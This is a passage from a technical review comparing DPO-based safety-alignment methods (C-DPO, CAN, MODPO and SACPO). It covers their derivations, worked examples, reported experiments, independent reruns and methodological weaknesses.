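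A model with an average cost just below zero can also give many unsafe answers. If the costs roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.7, about 49 per cent of answers have a cost above zero. The same estimate gives 22 per cent for λ = 1 and 13 per cent for Beaver-v1, close to the 9 per cent that Peng and colleagues counted for Beaver-v1 on other prompts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the λ = 0.4 model gives more harmful answers than the λ = 1 model. When a user in one of their examples asks how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, the λ = 1 model discusses licences and customs declarations, whereas the λ = 0.4 model explains how to scout a route and hide the goods from customs officials.

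### What the safety guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues say C-DPO gives a safety guarantee that plain DPO lacks, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the claim. The guarantee rests on a proof that, at the right λ, the model with the best combined score also solves the constrained problem. The constraint limits only the average cost, so even a perfect solution allows safety compensation, in which very safe responses offset unsafe ones.

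The proof also assumes ideal conditions. At least one possible model must stay strictly below the limit, which is easy to accept. Training must be able to reach any distribution over answers, and there must be enough new labels to recover the combined score exactly. The last two conditions do not hold with 15,000 pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model and labels that are not random draws. Even if they did, the result would apply only to harm as the cost model measures it.

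In practice, C-DPO returns a model only if its measured average cost is below the limit. This check is useful, but anyone could apply it to several plain-DPO models and keep the most helpful one that passes. It is also less strict than the check in HC-RLHF, which uses held-out prompts and allows for sampling error. C-DPO measures cost on training prompts and then picks the best of up to 15 models, which favours models whose measured costs were low by chance.

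The chosen model stayed below the limit on the test prompts, but the scores came from the same cost model that was used to label its training pairs and adjust λ. Liu and colleagues used no other evaluator for their main results. They also used a single random seed throughout, so the experiment does not show how much the outcome would vary between runs.

### CAN finds λ before training

C-DPO needs a DPO run and 4,000 new answers for each value of λ tested. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced constrained alignment via dualization (CAN) in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. CAN finds the best λ first, then trains the model only once.

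It uses the exact solution behind DPO, which reweights the reference model's answers according to their reward, but replaces the reward with $r - \lambda c$. One can therefore collect answers from the reference model, score them once, and reweight them to calculate the best model's average cost at any λ without training a language model.

CAN states its constraint as an improvement over the reference model: the average cost must fall by at least a margin $b$. If $\bar{c}_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's average cost, the best λ is the non-negative number that minimises

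$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big(c(x,y) - \bar{c}_{\text{ref}} + b\big)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This formula is the dual function that C-DPO minimises by repeated training. It is convex, so an ordinary optimiser can find its minimum from a table of scores.

Take the running pair again, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often. Its average cost is +0.5, so a margin of 0.5 asks for an average of zero. The function becomes

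$$D(\lambda) = \ln\!\left(\tfrac12 e^{2.0-3\lambda} + \tfrac12 e^{0.5+2\lambda}\right),$$

which is lowest at λ ≈ 0.38. There, B's combined score is about 0.41 higher than A's, so B should win 60 per cent of the labels. DPO on those labels leads to a model that gives A 40 per cent of the time, for an average cost of exactly zero. If the labels always favoured the higher score, as in the C-DPO experiment, B would win every time and training would push A towards zero. CAN draws its labels at random, so the strength of the preference survives. This matters more for CAN than for C-DPO, which can correct an overshoot by lowering λ in the next round.

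Huang and colleagues also found that C-DPO's update wrongly allows λ to become negative. A negative λ would raise an answer's score for being harmful. This could happen if a model easily met the limit without the cost term, but it did not happen in the published experiment, where λ stayed near 0.4.

CAN has two versions. MoCAN, the model-based version, scores answers with explicit reward and cost models. PeCAN, the preference-based version, first trains two language models with plain DPO, one on the helpfulness labels and one on the safety labels. The log-ratio between each of these models and the reference model acts as an implicit reward, as in any DPO model. PeCAN adds the helpfulness log-ratio to λ times the safety log-ratio, labels the pairs by the total, and trains a third model on the relabelled pairs. If the first two models had learned their preferences perfectly, PeCAN and MoCAN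 would produce the same label probabilities.

Either version still involves three trained models. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) object to the memory this takes and propose a method that needs two in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in CAN's reward and cost models do limited damage, but the proof assumes that the truly best model would still meet the constraint as measured by the imperfect cost model. Du and colleagues point out that this assumption is hard to verify.

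### CAN's own results

Huang and colleagues trained the reproduced Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. For MoCAN they used version 1.0 of the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models, as Liu and colleagues had. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts to calculate λ. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable value, but with fewer than 100 answers per prompt, λ was too high for strict margins, probably because a small sample contains too few of the very safe answers that a strict margin depends on. Training each model took about 15 hours on one GPU.

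They first tested whether the offline calculation predicts the results of training. For eight values of λ, they compared the predicted fall in average cost with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall measured after training.

| λ | Predicted fall in cost | Measured fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
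| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions lie within the interval, and in the other two cases the model became slightly safer than predicted. This is good evidence that the calculation predicts safety as the cost model measures it. As with C-DPO, though, that cost model also shaped the training. The results also show that training with a small λ can make the model more harmful than it was at the start. This happened at λ = 0.1, because reward dominated the labels.

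Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo compare each model's answers with the starting model's, using safety prompts from the Safe RLHF project and helpfulness prompts from AlpacaEval, a general instruction-following test. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN had the highest safety win rate of the methods tested. The baselines included Beaver-v1 and plain DPO trained on either the annotators' helpfulness labels or their safety labels. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attributed this to PeCAN's implicit rewards, which predicted the annotators' choices less reliably than the explicit scoring models did.

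These baselines are better than C-DPO's because plain DPO gets both kinds of label. However, MoCAN learns from labels that two fixed models produced, while the plain-DPO baselines learn from annotators who often disagreed, so part of MoCAN's lead could come from more consistent labels, whatever the value of λ. A model could also win safety comparisons by staying helpful, because the prompt introduces GPT-4-turbo as a judge of safety but then includes an instruction to evaluate "the helpfulness and quality" of the answers before it lists the harms to look for.

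### The rerun of MoCAN and PeCAN

Nobody outside Liu's group seems to have published a rerun of C-DPO. Kim and colleagues cite it without testing it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, describe C-DPO and CAN as methods that relabel pairs using auxiliary models, but leave both out of their experiments.

CAN has had one independent test. Kim and colleagues trained MoCAN and PeCAN with the unmodified public code on the original starting model and dataset. They took a range of λ values from the CAN paper, so they tested the relabelling and training but not the offline search for λ. They scored responses with the later "unified" reward and cost models. On their helpfulness scale, 0 is their own fine-tuned Alpaca model and 10 is DPO-HELPFUL.

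| Method | λ | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 5.97 | 40.5% |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 6.51 | 40.1% |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 6.02 | 45.1% |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 5.97 | 49.8% |
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 5.35 | 48.4% |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 0.85 | 87.9% |
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 0.61 | 90.6% |

At most 50 per cent of MoCAN's answers were safe. Without any safety training, Alpaca-7B had a harmless ratio of 44 per cent in Peng and colleagues' test, so MoCAN hardly seems to have improved on its starting point. DPO-SAFEBETTER, which only filters the data, matched MoCAN's best harmless ratio and scored 9.0 for helpfulness. PeCAN did become safe, but it lost nearly all the gain in helpfulness. Huang and colleagues also found the opposite order for MoCAN and PeCAN.

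Some of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Huang and colleagues report falls in average cost and wins against the starting model. A model can do well on both by giving less harmful answers that are still unsafe, and their paper gives no harmless ratio to compare with Kim and colleagues' figures. The findings don't conflict at λ = 0.1, where Huang and colleagues' own results predict a less safe model. The helpfulness tests also differ. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, on which a cautious model loses little, whereas Kim and colleagues score answers to mostly risky prompts, where refusals lose points. PeCAN's low helpfulness in the rerun may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles everyday questions.

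The change of cost model does not explain much. Kim and colleagues scored several of their other models with both versions, and the harmless ratios for plain DPO and Safe RLHF differed by less than four points. The newer cost model uses a narrower scale, on which the distance between DPO-HELPFUL and DPO-HARMLESS is about a quarter smaller. In the CAN paper, raising λ from 0.1 to 2.0 lowered MoCAN's average cost by about 6.4 points, which should correspond to nearly 5 points on the newer scale, but in the rerun it fell by 1.4.

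MoCAN's helpfulness also hardly changed, although λ increased twentyfold and Huang and colleagues had found a clear trade-off. This suggests that λ had much less influence on the labels or the training in the rerun than in the original experiment. The cause could be a difference between the public code and the code used for the paper, a default setting, or an error in the rerun. PeCAN responded strongly to λ, so any fault is probably in something specific to MoCAN, such as how it obtains or combines the explicit scores. Kim and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and do not report looking into the discrepancy. Scoring their MoCAN models with the version 1.0 cost model would show whether the original fall in cost reappears. If it does, the choice of judge matters more for MoCAN than for the other models; if it doesn't, the training failed to reproduce the original result.

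## MODPO against plain DPO on weighted objectives

MODPO (multi-objective DPO) puts safety into the loss and leaves the helpfulness labels unchanged, whereas C-DPO and CAN put safety into the labels. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed it for developers who want a range of models, each with a different balance between objectives. The developer therefore chooses the weights directly, with no safety limit and no search for λ.

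With $n$ objectives, the weights form a vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ of non-negative numbers that add up to one. Safety training needs only two, $w$ for helpfulness and $1-w$ for harmlessness. (This $w$ is unrelated to the subscript in $y_w$.)

### A margin in the loss

Training has two stages. The first produces a reward model for harmlessness, $s(x,y)$. The second runs DPO on the helpfulness labels, with an extra term taken from that reward model:

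$$\ell_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w}\big[g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\big] - \frac{1-w}{w}\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

The term with $s$ is the margin. If the more helpful answer is also safer, the margin is positive and the model must favour that answer more strongly than under plain DPO. If the more helpful answer is less safe, the margin is negative and the loss is low even before the model favours that answer. At $w = 1$ the margin is zero, and the loss is plain DPO on helpfulness labels.

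The formula comes from the same algebra as DPO. Let $r$ be the helpfulness reward. The model that maximises $w\,r + (1-w)\,s$, less the KL penalty, satisfies

$$w\,r(x,y) + (1-w)\,s(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{w}\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1-w}{w}\,s(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{w}\log Z(x).$$

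The $Z(x)$ terms cancel as before, and the difference in $r$ between two answers is the expression inside σ in the loss. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted preferences match the annotators'. At that point, β times the gap in log-ratios equals the gap in the weighted sum, which is the condition for the best model. The proof needs the same ideal training conditions as C-DPO's and an accurate $s$.

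For the running pair, let $s$ be the cost with its sign reversed, so the unsafe answer A has $s = -3$ and the safe answer B has $s = 2$. A's weighted score is $2.0w - 3(1-w)$ and B's is $0.5w + 2(1-w)$. The two scores are equal at $w = 5/6.5 \approx 0.77$. The table assumes β = 1 and a reference model that gives only A and B, each with probability 1/2.

| Helpfulness weight $w$ | Score of A (unsafe) | Score of B (safe) | How often the best model gives A |
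|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 25% |
| 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 0.2 | −2.0 | 1.7 | 2% |

This turning point is the same as λ = 0.3 in Safe RLHF and C-DPO, because $w\,r - (1-w)\,c = w\,(r - \lambda c)$ with $\lambda = (1-w)/w$. The factor $w$ shrinks both scores relative to the KL penalty. At $w = 0.5$, for example, MODPO acts like C-DPO with λ = 1 and a KL penalty twice as strong.

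MODPO reaches B differently from relabelling. Suppose the data contain this pair once, with A marked as more helpful. A relabelling method would mark B as preferred instead. MODPO still pushes the model towards A, but at $w = 0.5$ the initial push is only about 1/37 as strong as in plain DPO. If an annotator had preferred B, the push towards B would be about four times as strong as in plain DPO. The optimal model favours B because 18 per cent of labels would favour B under the Bradley-Terry model, and their stronger push outweighs that of the rest. With one label per pair, the model has to learn to favour B from similar pairs in which annotators preferred the safe answer.

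Zhou and colleagues also show that the second-stage labels can be random, in which case the margin supplies all the guidance. They used this version to combine three objectives in a question-answering task. So the safety signal in MODPO enters through the loss, though it still comes from harmlessness labels.

### Trade-off fronts

Each trained model can be plotted as a point on a graph by its helpfulness and harmlessness scores. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the trade-off front, or Pareto front. A method is better than its rival if its front lies further out, offering more helpfulness at the same level of harmlessness.

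Because $w$ is part of the MODPO loss, each new value requires another training run, so a front with six points takes six runs. The harmlessness reward model needs training only once. More recent methods avoid the repeated runs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that a single model, given the desired weights at the start of its prompt, matched or beat separately trained RLHF models on BeaverTails.

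Another reason to compare whole fronts is that the same weight can represent different trade-offs in different methods. Even within MODPO, a weight's effect depends on the scales of the two rewards. When a user asked how to sell drugs, Zhou and colleagues' $w = 0$ model refused outright, while their $w = 0.4$ model began by declining and then suggested finding out which drugs were in demand locally.

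*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that MODPO and similar methods cannot recover the full Pareto front, and proposes maximising one objective under a constraint on the other. The objection is hard to accept for an ideal model, because a well-chosen fixed weight can replace the constraint, as in Safe RLHF, if the developer also tunes β. It is more convincing for real training runs, which may miss parts of the front.

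### The 2023 safety experiment

Zhou and colleagues started from the reproduced Alpaca-7B and used a 10,000-item subset of BeaverTails, with 5 per cent held out for testing. They tried $w$ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each with β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. They trained a model with plain DPO on the harmlessness labels and used its implicit reward as the harmlessness reward. Swapping the roles of the two datasets, or using an explicit reward model, made no consistent difference.

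The main competitor was multi-objective RLHF, which uses PPO to maximise the same weighted sum of rewards. Zhou and colleagues also included two simple ways to get a balance out of plain DPO:

- *DPO loss weighting* trains one model on both sets of labels, multiplying the helpfulness loss by $w$ and the harmlessness loss by $1-w$. This has much the same effect as changing the share of safety data in a mix.
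- *DPO soups* trains one model on each set of labels and then averages their parameters, again with weights $w$ and $1-w$. It needs only two training runs for the whole front.

All three DPO-based methods are DPO-HELPFUL at $w = 1$ and DPO-HARMLESS at $w = 0$, because MODPO uses its first-stage model there. Any real advantage for MODPO must therefore appear at the four weights in between.

One theoretical reason to expect MODPO to outperform loss weighting is that it adds the two scores, whereas a weighted loss averages the two probabilities of winning. For the running pair at $w = 0.6$, the best model under a weighted loss gives the unsafe answer 49 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent under MODPO. Making A ten times as harmful would hardly change the 49 per cent, because B already wins nearly every harmlessness comparison. Lowering $w$ to 0.3 would reduce the weighted-loss figure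 to 25 per cent, but it would also affect pairs in which the unsafe answer is only slightly harmful.

In the test that included these baselines, Zhou and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from the BeaverTails reward and cost models, then used the same reward and cost models to score the trained models. MODPO beat both loss weighting and soups at both values of β. Zhou and colleagues show the fronts only as plots and don't report the size of the gap or which of the middle weights had the largest one. Every method learned from the same simulated annotators, so better labels cannot explain the result. But the test measures how well each method satisfies a known scoring rule, and people might judge the answers differently. The plots also favour lucky results because Zhou and colleagues tested each model every tenth of an epoch and kept the points that lay on a front.

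MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO tended to be more helpful, while RLHF was slightly more harmless, perhaps because models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn that refusing is safe. Zhou and colleagues then repeated this comparison with the human labels, using GPT-4 to judge harmlessness and GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness. MODPO again had the better front, and each model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for RLHF. The researchers left loss weighting and soups out of this test, so the 2023 paper never compares MODPO with a balanced form of plain DPO on human labels.

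### Later tests of MODPO

Some later results labelled "MODPO" come from a different algorithm. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists a "MODPO" baseline that scored 65 per cent for harmlessness and 64 per cent for helpfulness on a dialogue dataset. This baseline uses controllable DPO, which writes the desired level of each objective into the prompt and has no margin from a reward model, so its scores don't measure how well Zhou and colleagues' loss performs.

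Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeat the original comparison most closely, in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*. They trained a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails at the same six weights and scored it with the public reward and cost models. MODPO generally had a better front than soups or loss weighting, as in 2023, though the evidence is again a plot. They also tested a method that trains two models with plain DPO and combines their predictions for each token during generation. In this experiment, it beat MODPO without changing the DPO loss, but it requires running both models for every answer.

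Li and colleagues also found that in 54 per cent of the BeaverTails pairs, the more helpful answer was not the more harmless one. As they raised that share from 0 to 90 per cent in training sets of equal size, the fronts of both MODPO and soups steadily worsened. The margin evidently does not remove the difficulty of learning from pairs like A and B.

In *MidPO*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Alpaca-7B on about 74,000 PKU-SafeRLHF entries and ran MODPO at a single weight, 0.5. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with Alpaca-7B's on three sets of prompts, and the figures below are averages over the three.

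| Method | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, helpfulness labels | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| MODPO, $w = 0.5$ | 57.4% | 51.5% |
| Plain DPO, safety labels on safe-unsafe pairs | 71.6% | 47.9% |

MODPO closed about half of the safety gap between the two plain-DPO models and gave up about a quarter of the helpfulness gap. That is a reasonable compromise, but Qi and colleagues did not train plain DPO on a mix of the two label sets, and such a model might have done as well. Their human evaluation does not help settle this. Its six win rates match, apart from rounding, those they report for DeepSeek-V3 on a different set of prompts, so one of the two tables is probably wrong.

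Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison with mixed data in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. They ran the official MODPO code with equal weights on a fine-tuned Llama 3, using safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to evaluate answers to AdvBench's malicious prompts, and a language model to compare answers to AlpacaEval's ordinary requests with those of the starting model.

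| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Plain DPO on the mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| DPO soups | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| Two DPO models combined while writing | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| Plain DPO on selected pairs (RSDPO-W) | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| Plain DPO on rewritten prompts (MORA) | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MODPO beat plain DPO on the mixed data by 13 points for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness. With about 500 malicious prompts, each harmlessness rate has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the 13-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The helpfulness gap is less certain. MODPO also did better than soups on both measures. However, the researchers tried only one mix, and a larger share of safety data would probably have made plain DPO more harmless. The labels for the two objectives also come from different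 prompts here, so there are few pairs like A and B, whose labels conflict directly.

The advantage was less consistent when Huang, Lin and colleagues added truthfulness as a third objective and trained the models on the objectives one after another. Across the four combinations of two base models and two helpfulness datasets, MODPO scored 4 to 32 points higher than plain DPO on harmlessness. On helpfulness, it scored half a point higher in two combinations, but 3 and 12 points lower in the others. It was less truthful in all four.

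The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to whether the loss or the data matters more. In RSDPO-W, the model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and plain DPO trains on the pair with the widest gap in score. RSDPO-W scored 25 points higher than MODPO on harmlessness and 5 points lower on helpfulness. MORA, the method proposed by Huang, Lin and colleagues, replaces the pure safety prompts with prompts that combine a harmful request with an innocent one. The model answers them, and plain DPO trains it to prefer its best safe answer to its worst unsafe one. MORA scored higher than MODPO on both measures.

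Qi and colleagues found something similar with plain relabelling. They kept each helpfulness label if the cost model rated the preferred answer safe, swapped it otherwise, and trained on the result with the original DPO loss. On 939 risky questions, this model's answers beat Alpaca-7B's 85 per cent of the time for safety and 67 per cent for helpfulness, compared with 66 and 56 per cent for MODPO. The cost model that decided the swaps also scored safety, which favours relabelling, although MODPO's margin came from a safety reward model as well. A separate reward model, not used for the swaps, scored helpfulness. Neither paper reports a run of MODPO on the improved data, so the margin might improve results there too.

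## SACPO: DPO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) introduces SACPO, which runs DPO on helpfulness labels and then again on harmlessness labels. MODPO instead trains for helpfulness and safety together.

The safety stage differs from ordinary DPO-HARMLESS in two settings. Its reference model is the finished helpfulness model instead of the original one, and its KL penalty has strength β/λ instead of β. A larger λ weakens the penalty, so the safety labels can move the model further from that reference. SACPO is therefore two plain-DPO runs in sequence, with no new loss. It needs no reward model, cost model or relabelled pairs, and the two stages can use different prompts.

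### Why the stages add up

The derivation starts from the best model for the combined score $r - \lambda c$, which Safe RLHF, C-DPO and CAN also aim for:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the right-hand side splits in two:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \Big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,c(x,y)\Big).$$

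Apart from a constant for each prompt, the part in square brackets is the best model for helpfulness alone. Calling that model $\pi_r$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Y(x)}\,\pi_r(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,c(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Y(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the DPO solution again, with $\pi_r$ as the reference model, safety ($-c$) as the reward and β/λ as the KL strength. Solving for $-c$ and comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels $Y(x)$, as $Z(x)$ cancelled in plain DPO. The loss for the safety stage is

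$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\Big),$$

where $y_w$ is now the answer that annotators ranked as less harmful.

As with C-DPO, $\pi^*$ at the right λ solves the problem with a limit on average cost. Wachi and colleagues point out that the factorisation depends on the KL penalty and fails for other measures of drift.

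In the running pair, the unsafe answer A has a reward 1.5 higher than B's. With β = 0.1, the helpfulness stage therefore gives A a lead of 1.5/0.1 = 15 nats (natural-log units) in log-ratio, a factor of about 3.3 million. B's cost is 5 lower, so the safety stage shifts the log-ratio 5λ/0.1 = 50λ nats toward B.

| λ | KL strength in the safety stage | Shift toward B | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
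| 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 nats | A by 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 15 nats | neither |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50 nats | B by 35 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 200 nats | B by 185 |

The choice flips from A to B at λ = 0.3, as it does in Safe RLHF and C-DPO and at the equivalent weight in MODPO. With β this small, the flip is abrupt. If the original model gives A and B equally often, the best model gives A 92 per cent of the time at λ = 0.25 and 8 per cent at λ = 0.35. Other pairs flip at other values, so the average cost over a dataset changes more gradually.

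Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so in theory safety could come first. The safety stage would use strength β/λ and move the pair 50λ nats toward B. The helpfulness stage would then use strength β and move it 15 nats toward A. The same argument applies to several safety goals, with one stage for each.

The theorem also implies that safety training should not change the model's behaviour on a harmless prompt if every answer to it is equally safe, because the factor $\exp(-\lambda c/\beta)$ is then the same for all of them.

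### Choosing λ, and the bounds for finite data

SACPO has no step that finds the right λ. Wachi and colleagues decided against C-DPO's repeated updates to λ because each update needs another training run and relies on a noisy estimate of the model's safety. Instead, they trained models at several values of λ and compared them. They set no numerical limit on cost in their experiments, so the constraint enters only through the choice of λ.

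They also prove bounds on how far the trained model can fall short of the ideal one, in both reward and safety, when data are finite. The proofs assume that the true reward and safety scores are linear functions of features that the estimated scores also use, with bounded weights on those features. The proofs also assume that training finds the exact optimum for the estimated scores. The safety bound further requires the model to meet the safety limit according to those estimates.

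Even under these assumptions, the bounds are loose. They contain the factor $\exp(2\Gamma/\beta)$, where Γ is the sum of the uncertainty in the reward, λ times the uncertainty in safety, and a term for the error in λ. At β = 0.1, a Γ of only 0.5 multiplies the bound by about 22,000. The formula shows why more data and a better λ help, but it gives no useful guarantee for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 pairs.

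### The 2024 experiments

Wachi and colleagues trained the reproduced Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The helpfulness stage used β = 0.1, and the safety stage used β/λ = 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 or 0.01, which correspond to λ = 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each stage ran for three passes over the data and took about an hour on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B, judging helpfulness on 129 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval and harmlessness on 83 red-teaming prompts from the Safe RLHF project. Wachi and colleagues used separate prompts because, in early tests that used the same risky prompts for both, GPT-4 rated some safe models as more helpful than the researchers did. Their Safe RLHF baseline was the released Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues had trained under similar conditions.

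| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Plain DPO, helpfulness labels, β = 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Plain DPO, harmlessness labels, β = 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |

The claim that SACPO outperforms Safe RLHF is based on three of the four SACPO models beating Beaver-v1 on both measures. Plain DPO on the harmlessness labels also beat Beaver-v1 on both, though by only a point on helpfulness, so the safety lead over Safe RLHF doesn't depend on having two stages. At β/λ = 0.025, the helpfulness stage seems to add 8 points of helpfulness at about the same level of safety. This comparison somewhat favours SACPO, because Wachi and colleagues report DPO on harmlessness labels at only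 one value of β, and a stronger penalty might have kept more of the original model's helpfulness.

The safety stage also reduced helpfulness on ordinary requests, by 6 points at the strongest KL penalty and 16 at the weakest. At β/λ = 0.01, less than half of the gain from the helpfulness stage remained. Under the theorem, this loss can occur only if harmlessness matters on ordinary requests, which is possible because annotators also ranked pairs of safe answers for harmlessness. The other explanation is that real training is imprecise, and what the model learns from risky prompts also affects its answers to harmless ones.

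With so few prompts, the size of these differences is uncertain. Assuming the two models' results are independent, SACPO's 11-point safety lead over Beaver-v1 at β/λ = 0.025 has a margin of error of about 13 points, and its 9-point helpfulness lead has a margin of about 12. Wachi and colleagues describe their results as statistically meaningful because the win rates barely changed when GPT-4 graded every answer three times. This shows that GPT-4 grades consistently, but not how much the results would change with other prompts or another training run.

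#### Changing the order

Wachi and colleagues also trained for safety first, with a KL strength of 0.01, and then for helpfulness at four strengths from 0.01 to 0.1. (The paper's results list 0.05 twice, but its settings show that the last value should be 0.1.) Only the run with 0.01 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness has an exact counterpart among the helpfulness-first models. It won 67.2 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons and 80.7 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons, against 62.7 and 79.3 per cent for its counterpart. The gaps are well within sampling error, as the theory predicts.

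The largest departure they report came from the safety-first model trained with a penalty of 0.01 in both stages, which won only 42.8 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons. They suggest that the model's limited capacity or imperfect optimisation may be responsible. However, none of the helpfulness-first models used 0.01 for helpfulness, so this result does not isolate the effect of order. Two consecutive stages with a very weak penalty may simply have damaged the model.

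#### Replacing DPO with KTO

Because the stages are separate, each can use a different algorithm. Wachi and colleagues tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs of answers. Using KTO for helpfulness and DPO for safety worked well. At β/λ = 0.025, the model scored 72.5 per cent for helpfulness and 78.9 per cent for harmlessness. At 0.01, it scored 85.6 per cent for harmlessness, the highest figure in the study.

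KTO failed in the safety stage. Its best harmlessness win rate was 53 per cent, and with the weakest penalty the model was less safe than Alpaca-7B. Wachi and colleagues suspect that KTO does not suit safety training but leave the reason open. The labels may be part of the reason. Both answers in a pair can be unsafe, so if the researchers labelled the less harmful one as desirable, KTO would have treated many unsafe answers as good examples. DPO would have learned only that one answer was worse than the other.

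#### Merging the two stages

P-SACPO, the practical version, avoids a new training run for each λ. It trains one safety stage with a large λ, then takes a weighted average of the parameters of the safety-trained model (weight $q$) and the helpfulness model (weight $1-q$). If averaging parameters had the same effect as averaging log-probabilities, the merged model would be the SACPO solution for $q$ times the large λ. Nothing guarantees this for a neural network, so the evidence for merging is experimental.

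| Merged model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| P-SACPO, $q$ = 0.25 | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| P-SACPO, $q$ = 0.5 | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| P-SACPO, $q$ = 0.75 | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Two separate DPO models, equal weights | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Two separate DPO models, safest mix | 69.4% | 69.0% |

Compared with the safety-trained model (β/λ = 0.01), merging at $q$ = 0.75 recovered nearly 14 points of helpfulness and lost less than 3 points of harmlessness. This trade-off was better than that of any single SACPO run, although theory predicts no advantage from merging.

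The last two rows are merges of a model trained only on helpfulness labels with one trained only on harmlessness labels, the same idea as the DPO soups in the MODPO experiments. P-SACPO with $q$ = 0.75 beat the safest of these merges by 7 points on helpfulness and 8 on harmlessness. This is some evidence that training in sequence helps, but both gaps are within the margin of error for so few prompts.

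#### The missing baseline

Safe RLHF and the soups are the only baselines in the paper that use both sets of labels. Wachi and colleagues did not test a single run of plain DPO on both sets combined, so their results do not show whether two stages do better than one.

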